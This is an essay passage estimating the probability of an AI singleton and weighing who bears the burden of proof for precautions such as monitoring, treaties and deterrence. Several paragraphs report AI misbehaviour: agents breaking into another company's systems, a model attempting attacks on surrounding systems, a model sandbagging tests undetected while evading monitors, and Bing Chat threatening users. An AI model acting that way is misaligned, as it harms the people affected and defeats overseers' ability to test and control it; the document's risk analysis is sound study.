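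Historical cases such as the American nuclear monopoly are better comparisons for the later links, but they involve people and states rather than AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a small example from computing. Other governments started rival programmes within a few years of hearing about it, which suggests that others will respond to a leader they fear. But Japan's machines never gave it a threatening lead, so the project doesn't show whether those rivals could have caught up with a leader whose method worked.

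Dreyfus was right about the AI programs of his time but wrong to write as though nothing very different would follow. Sceptics about a singleton could make the same mistake by generalising from today's systems, which have close rivals and depend on other people's chips and electricity. The claim that no system like these could take over the world is much easier to defend than the claim that no AI ever could.

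## How to weigh inconclusive evidence

The leading AI systems of 2026 are close rivals. This can change how probable a singleton seems, even though it doesn't prove that one will never emerge. How much it changes that probability depends on how surprising such close competition would be if a singleton were going to emerge.

To use illustrative numbers, suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent probability that an AI singleton will eventually form. She thinks there was a 95 per cent chance that the leading systems would be close in capability today if no singleton will ever form, and a 70 per cent chance if one will. The second figure is still high because a singleton could form decades from now, after a long period of competition.

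| | A singleton will form | None will form |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of close rivals today | 70% | 95% |
| The two multiplied | 14% | 76% |

Her new probability is the singleton's share of the bottom row:

P(singleton | close rivals) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.76) ≈ 16%

So the evidence proves nothing, but it lowers her estimate by about a fifth. Had she found one system far ahead of the others, the same assumptions would have raised her estimate to 60 per cent. She expected close rivals, so finding them changes her estimate only a little, whereas a large gap would have surprised her much more. Anyone who treats close competition as evidence against a singleton has to accept that a large gap would be evidence for one, and probably much stronger evidence.

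The result depends heavily on the 70 per cent figure. Someone who expects runaway growth only after AI does most AI research might put it at 94 per cent and still end up at almost exactly 20 per cent. Someone who had expected the first company with general AI to be years ahead might put it at 30 per cent and drop to about 7 per cent. They disagree about what a singleton's early years would look like, even though they share the same prior and accept the same facts.

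Five years of close competition may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because all five may have the same explanation, for example that people were still doing most of the research. Treating them as five independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake, and would lower the 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

### When missing evidence counts

Nobody has yet caught an AI close to taking over the world. As with the drug that showed no side effects, this counts only as far as people could expect to find something. If a singleton is coming but there was only a 5 per cent chance of a clear warning by now, the lack of one lowers a 20 per cent estimate to about 19. If there was a 90 per cent chance of a warning, it lowers the estimate to about 2. (Both figures assume that there would be no false alarms.)

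In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the chance of extinction by extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far. The estimate would probably be very low, but it would describe current AI and not the future systems that people worry about. A count of failed takeovers has the same limitation.

### Arguments that may be wrong

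Some sceptics offer more than a trend. They have an argument that an AI singleton, or the general AI it needs, is impossible. But an argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the event, and A means the argument against it is sound. An expert who calculates a risk gives only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the expert's argument is sound.

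Suppose an argument that an AI singleton is impossible is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and that a singleton would have a 10 per cent chance if the argument failed. A singleton could then emerge only if the argument fails, so its probability is 0.05 × 0.10, which is 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. If the argument showed only that a singleton is very unlikely, the probability would be slightly higher. The argument still reduces the probability greatly, from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. To reduce it much further, people would need to be more confident in the argument or have another reason to doubt that a singleton will emerge.

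The effect is greater when the claimed risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is wrong, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

They look for mistakes in three places:

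- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- **Model.** The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

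Serious mistakes are not rare, even in work that has been checked. One analysis cited by Ord and colleagues estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Retraction catches only the worst errors. Arguments about what machines can never do have a poorer record than medical papers, as the old claims about translation showed, so 95 per cent confidence in most of them would be generous.

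The formula also applies to arguments that a singleton is inevitable. Such an argument may be wrong, so anyone who is 95 per cent sure that it is sound should still put the probability of a singleton below 100 per cent.

One could object that this reasoning might also forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two worries cancel out. A singleton is different because people have described ways one might form.

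### Several arguments with one weak point

A second argument helps if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Suppose each of three arguments would rule out a singleton if sound, and has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. Suppose also that a singleton has a 10 per cent chance if all three are unsound.

| Arguments | Chance that all fail | Chance of a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 2% |
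| Three, independent | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Three that share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 10.1% | 1% |

In the last row each argument is still 80 per cent likely to be sound, but half of its 20 per cent chance of failure comes from the shared assumption. If that assumption is false, all three arguments fail. Adding a hundred more arguments with the same assumption would not bring the chance of a singleton below 1 per cent.

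The usual arguments against a single dominant AI overlap in this way. The claims that improvement will be slow, that capability is spread across the economy and that rivals will keep up all depend to some extent on the assumption that an AI will keep needing knowledge, hardware and cooperation from others. An AI that could do without these would weaken all three claims. Most of these arguments only make a singleton less likely in the first place, but adding them up calls for the same caution.

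### How physicists ruled out a disaster

The best model for ruling something out comes from particle physics. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

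First, the black holes would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists have derived this effect in several ways, and it also follows from the more general quantum mechanical principle that an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it. No such law would protect these black holes.

If black holes made at the collider didn't vanish, many would start with an electric charge, and so would any that form in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth and the Sun with more than enough energy to produce the same black holes. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates about 7 × 10²⁶ such collisions in the Sun over four billion years, compared with 10¹⁷ in ten years at the collider. Charged black holes from these collisions would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, yet neither has been destroyed.

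That leaves black holes that are stable and neutral. This combination is odd because the process that would remove their charge depends on the same quantum principles as the process that would make them vanish. It is also the hardest case to exclude by looking at the Earth, because neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they could pass through the planet, while a few made at the collider might be slow enough to stay.

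Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, which would stop even fast-moving black holes. In the theories that allow such black holes, gravity behaves unusually at short distances, and the danger depends on the distance at which it returns to normal. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every distance falls into at least one of them. Where a quantity was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

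This case is strong because its arguments are varied. A mistake about how black holes vanish wouldn't affect the evidence from the ages of white dwarfs. The arguments share some physics, so they aren't perfectly independent, but a single error is unlikely to undermine them all.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the astronomical argument ultimately depended on eight particular white dwarfs, and that the official safety report went further than Giddings and Mangano by saying that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument can support a probability that low, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is vastly larger.

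The safety argument for an earlier collider in the United States had already proved faulty. The collider ran for five years under a safety report that relied on the Earth's survival so far, before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. They corrected for this and still got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the report's conclusion held. Ord and colleagues thought the safety case for the newer collider was much stronger because it had several layers, but they wanted more work on the chance of error before anyone treated it as final.

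A safety case also covers only what it was made for. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) re-examined the black-hole question in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*.

Häggström's point that AI has no comparable safety case still holds. The physicists could work out what a black hole would do from well-tested theories, point to billions of years of similar collisions, and cover every possibility with at least one argument. Nobody has a theory of that quality about what an AI far above the human level would do, or how far ahead of its rivals it could get. There is also no record of earlier superintelligences that failed to take over, and the known arguments against a singleton don't cover several of the ways one could arise.

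So sceptics can't yet justify a probability for a singleton anywhere near as low as the one the physicists reached for their scenario, though none of this makes a singleton likely.

### Multiplying many steps

Another way to reach a low probability is to break a forecast into steps and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

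| Step by 2043 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
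| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Few of these figures look extreme on their own. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is about 58 per cent. If it were 75 per cent, the final answer would rise from 0.4 per cent to nearly 6 per cent.

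They warn that a forecaster may overlook other ways to reach the same result, or may give a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

The second error can be huge. Take the five links that lead to an AI singleton, and suppose that the world is one of two kinds, with equal probability. In one kind, AI is powerful and hard to contain, and each link has a 90 per cent chance. In the other, each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who considers each link separately will put it at 50 per cent, multiply, and get 3 per cent. The right answer is

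½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

If the first link holds, the world is probably of the first kind, and the chance that the second link holds rises from 50 to 82 per cent. A forecaster who forgets this will underestimate the chance that every link holds by a factor of ten. People can also overestimate it by imagining a vivid story in which every step seems to follow naturally from the last.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did try to avoid the error. They assumed, for instance, that a world close to success would build chip factories much faster than we do today and face a greater risk of war. But they doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much, and anyone who expects more help from AI should assign higher probabilities to several of the later steps.

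The forecast's deadline is still far off, so nobody can score it yet. Since 2023 the first step has come to look more than 60 per cent likely, because general models now write large programs and prove famous conjectures. But even if we treat the first two steps as certain, the other eight give a probability of only 1.7 per cent. Treating the third step, on cost, as certain too raises it to 10 per cent. The concern about regulation looks reasonable, since the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

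Experts now give much higher probabilities than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that general AI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039. The survey's definition was easier to meet because it left out physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker. But removing the requirement for robots from the 2023 estimate raises it only to 0.7 per cent, so most of the gap has other causes.

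One response is to give each step a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. His best estimate was about 1.6 per cent, and he argues that averages are misleading here because we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. That may describe the uncertainty well, but it can also mislead. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent, the risk is probably low, but the overall chance of catastrophe is still 8.6 per cent.

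### Whether the numbers mean anything

All the examples so far depend on numbers that somebody has to supply. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can supply them for human extinction caused by AI. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. But extinction by AI isn't much like anything that has happened. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can combine both methods for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. We have no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

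Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a good record is enough to trust a forecaster who gives no reasons. They argue that success in predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting an event so different, and that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

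They accept such forecasts as research but object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of them. They put the burden of evidence on whoever wants the restrictions.

Much of this applies to an AI singleton. There has never been one, and the choice of comparison can change the estimate greatly. For general AI by 2026, the rule of succession gave anything from 8 to 70 per cent, depending on the comparison. The November 2026 estimates of routes to extreme power concentration were mostly gut feeling, as their author said. The formula for flawed arguments also needs two guesses, because an argument's chance of being wrong can't be calculated from the argument itself. The point about scoring matters less if the dispute is between 5 and 30 per cent than if it is between 1 per cent and one in a million, because it takes far fewer forecasts to tell 5 from 30 per cent.

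But people who refuse to give a number still have a view. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor speak of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and that readers will interpret such words very differently. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, a phrase that could mean 2 per cent or 30. The same month, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a figure that may be no better founded, but that people can compare with their own and argue with more easily.

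The Metaculus reply also gives an example of a numerical forecast doing better than verbal predictions. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators wrote that it would not happen, while the site's forecast rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion. This was a success, but an AI singleton, unlike an invasion, has no precedent.

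Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. The best objection to the essay came from a reader, who asked how they can know which way a policy would move that risk if nobody can estimate it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

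Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single number. Suppose that reasonable people put the prior probability of an AI singleton at 5 to 40 per cent. If they all accept the earlier figures for close rivals, the range becomes about 4 to 33 per cent. Every estimate falls, but they remain far apart because weak evidence can't reconcile very different priors. Both ends of a range also need reasons, and a range from 0 to 100 per cent gives no information about the probability.

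### What experts and forecasters say

No large recent survey asks directly about an AI singleton. The closest questions are about general AI and about disasters that AI might cause.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The panel gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

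| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures can't be used as the probability of a singleton, because an AI could take control without killing anyone, and people could use AI to kill a billion others without any system ending up in charge. But the difference between the columns shows that part of the disagreement about AI risk is about the speed of progress, which people will be able to observe by 2030.

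Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament on extinction risks, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, was 0.38 per cent. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

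Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, if to anyone, but the two groups' records on short-term questions give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38 per cent or 3 per cent. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, the groups had done equally well overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

AI progress continued to surprise both groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one that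 year. Before the end of November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

When an event given a 5 per cent chance happens, it is little evidence that the forecast was wrong, since one in twenty such events should happen. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year, while the same methods work well in other fields. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which forecasts generally matched outcomes but had systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas. A history of underestimating AI is a reason to raise forecasts of AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to expect a singleton, because faster progress everywhere doesn't put one system ahead.

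AI may soon help with the forecasting. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and experts think they still trail the best human forecasters on these. Forecasting each step towards a singleton after the first requires answering a question of this kind.

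Surveys also measure what researchers want, which is easy to confuse with what they expect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view while giving a catastrophe a 2 per cent chance, if the stakes seemed high enough. Another who put the chance at 20 per cent might oppose a pause because they thought it would fail.

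Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the answers would hide both. It would also treat the answers as separate measurements of the same thing, each with a little error, when many of the experts have read the same few arguments and started from different views of how the world works. The wide spread is good evidence against near certainty in either direction, except for someone with an argument that the other experts have missed.

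## Who bears the burden when decisions cannot wait

People can't postpone a decision the way they can leave a question open for years. If a government does nothing because it is unsure whether to restrict the most advanced AI, companies go on building it. Similarly, a town with a cracked bridge must either keep it open or close it tonight, even if its engineers don't know whether it is safe.

The burden of proof in decisions concerns what to do while a question is unsettled, unlike the burden in inquiry, which concerns what to believe and normally requires evidence from both sides. Of the four common rules for assigning a burden, the one based on how harmful an error would be fits decisions best. To apply it, people need to know how serious a precaution's drawbacks are, how much it helps and how bad the harm would be.

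### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of a possible loss *L*. If the loss has probability *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. It is worthwhile when this saving is greater than the cost, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, so *p* here should be the probability of a harmful one. The figures below are invented, including the loss of $50 trillion. That is less than half a year's world output, which makes it a very low estimate of the harm from permanently losing control of the world.

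| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss it removes | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the largest AI projects | $50 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Strict security and testing at every leading company | $1 trillion | 50% | 4% |
| A worldwide halt lasting decades | $10 trillion | 80% | 25% |

Someone who puts the probability at 10 per cent should support monitoring and strict security but oppose the halt. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent should support any of the three. These two people disagree a great deal about the danger, but only the halt requires them to settle their disagreement. (Each row assumes that nobody has taken the other precautions, which would leave less of the loss to remove.)

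### When the stakes are enormous

If the loss were a thousand times larger, the threshold for the halt would fall from 25 per cent to 1 in 4,000. Counting everybody who might ever live could make *L* so large that almost any chance of disaster would justify almost any measure, including a worldwide police state.

Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the promised sum until the formula favours handing over the wallet.

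The usual replies limit this kind of reasoning. People can count enormous losses on both sides, since a police state that prevented an AI singleton might itself last forever. They can treat all losses above a certain size as equally bad, or ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as most people do when they drive to the shops. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, though, and many small risks can add up to a large one. People can also demand evidence that a measure would work, because describing a huge loss is much easier than showing that a particular law would make it less likely.

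These limits matter most when the probability is tiny. At 5 per cent, taking a precaution is more like buying ordinary insurance than paying Pascal's mugger.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and find many bold claims with little support. They want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the conditions it would require, such as how societies build AI into their infrastructure. This is a good way to improve estimates of *p* and *r*, because people can examine a power grid today, but it doesn't reduce the possible loss.

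At least one group of scientists has set an explicit limit on the acceptable risk of a global catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. If cancelling the test would have eliminated the risk, Compton's limit implies that losing the world would have been about 330,000 times as bad as cancelling.

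Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk from superintelligence near Compton's limit, and fear that an arms race could push governments to accept a risk above 10 per cent. But Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from physics, which nobody can yet do for AI. If applied strictly, the limit would therefore forbid superintelligence until somebody found a much better way to measure the risk.

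### When developers have to rule out danger

Many AI companies already accept part of the burden of proof. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. A company may, for example, name a dangerous ability in advance, test each new model for it, and add protections if the tests can't rule it out, so that uncertainty counts against the developer. Several companies added such protections in 2025, when they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

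On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

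OpenAI acted on preliminary results without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said it would have government agencies test the model.

OpenAI also had reason to be careful because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an earlier test of hacking skills. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

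By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. The company also judged its new safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

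OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra behaved better than Sol, but its good behaviour was harder to verify. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

OpenAI's inability to rule out the danger led to a delay and more safeguards, but not a ban. Once it had confirmed the danger, OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough, although it had a strong commercial interest in the answer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), concedes that the leading companies largely set their own rules. He asks for mandatory national requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow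 or stop.

Hacking could help an AI obtain money, computers and secrets, so this kind of test is relevant to whether a system could turn a lead into control, though it covers only one way to do so.

### A ban until conditions are met

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, would put a much heavier burden on developers. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names supporters as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures.

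Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, its restrictions could last as long as a ban, because if scientists remained as divided as they are now, nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence, however confident its developers were.

Public support, unlike scientific consensus, isn't evidence of safety, since voters could approve of a dangerous system or reject a safe one. The reason to require public support is that everyone would bear the risk and should have a say in whether to take it. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

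### Evidence before restrictions

Others put the burden on whoever wants the restrictions. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and criticise several examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for advanced AI, partly because it addressed future harms that nobody had yet observed. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risks AI added to those of existing computer systems.

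Seventeen authors, including the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, propose a more moderate version, which would demand strong evidence before "highly committal" policies. This fits the threshold formula. A halt that costs $10 trillion needs a much higher probability of harm to justify it than monitoring that costs $50 billion, so demanding the same evidence for both would be a mistake.

Casper and colleagues reply that evidence of harm can be scarce for reasons other than safety. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched safely nine times before it exploded. They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose more about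 their systems.

They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. This is a reason to be suspicious when an AI company does the same, but the company may still be right that the evidence is too weak.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing is also becoming less reliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

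Waiting for conclusive evidence is especially risky with an AI singleton, because the most conclusive evidence would be a system that nobody could remove. Waiting can still be the better choice if a clear warning is likely to come before then. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a harmful singleton that would cause a $50 trillion loss, and strict security measures costing $1 trillion would halve that loss. Acting now would prevent $1.25 trillion in losses on average, for a net gain of $0.25 trillion.

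A government that waits for conclusive evidence pays only if the danger is real, but it benefits only if the evidence arrives in time.

| Chance of a timely warning if the danger is real | Average net gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.6 trillion | Wait |
| 21% | $0.25 trillion | About equal |
| 10% | $0.12 trillion | Act now |

These figures assume that the measures would cost the same and work equally well later, and that the warning is unmistakable. The last assumption makes waiting look better than it probably is. People who agree about the probability and the stakes can still reasonably disagree about whether to wait, because they may disagree about how quickly AI will pass from human-level to dominant. Those who expect this to take decades have good reason to delay expensive measures, while those who expect it to take weeks do not. In either case, it makes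 sense to start with cheap measures that make a timely warning more likely.

### Precautions that could backfire

The precautions discussed so far all reduce the danger, but a measure meant to prevent a singleton could make one more likely. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* summarises a debate in which the computer scientist Mark Miller argued that a pause would have this effect. He considers a superintelligent singleton the greatest danger and wants to keep power decentralised. Yudkowsky argued for an international treaty banning everyone from building superintelligence.

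Miller could be right if most companies obeyed a pause while a secret project continued, because the project would then have no close rivals. The authority that enforced the pause might also end up as the only one with advanced AI. Suppose a pause cut the existing chance of a harmful singleton by 40 per cent but added a new risk of 3 percentage points. The pause would then raise a 5 per cent chance to 6 per cent, but lower a 20 per cent chance to 15 per cent. So Miller and Yudkowsky might disagree about a pause partly because they disagree about how dangerous the world is without one.

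Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track advanced chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

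Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller risks. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think this risk is smaller than the one the world faces now. Monitoring chips addresses Miller's worry about secret projects, but only if inspectors find nearly all the chips. His worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, because the treaty would need a strong authority for decades.

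Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They also reject a monopoly strategy, in which one government project builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. They argue that China could see a large American project from satellites and would not wait for it to succeed.

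Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence among several powers instead. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by secretly interfering with its training and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would combine it with controls that keep AI chips from terrorists and with investment in each country's own chips and defences.

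This puts a heavy burden on the builder, because any rival that considers a project too dangerous may try to disable it. The builder has to reassure even the most nervous rival. A false alarm could start a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and clear agreements about what would provoke an attack.

Deterrence would work best against one large project that takes years and spies can find. It would work less well if decisive progress took only weeks or needed little hardware. It would also do little to stop an AI that gained control gradually while running ordinary businesses.

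### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour responses that people can adopt without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and failures and recover from them, the most neglected.

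A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail, or a power station that people can run by hand, is more resilient to storms, criminals and ordinary software faults as well as to a singleton. If the everyday benefits of such a measure cover its cost, then *C* in the threshold formula is zero or less, and the measure is worthwhile however small the chance of a singleton.

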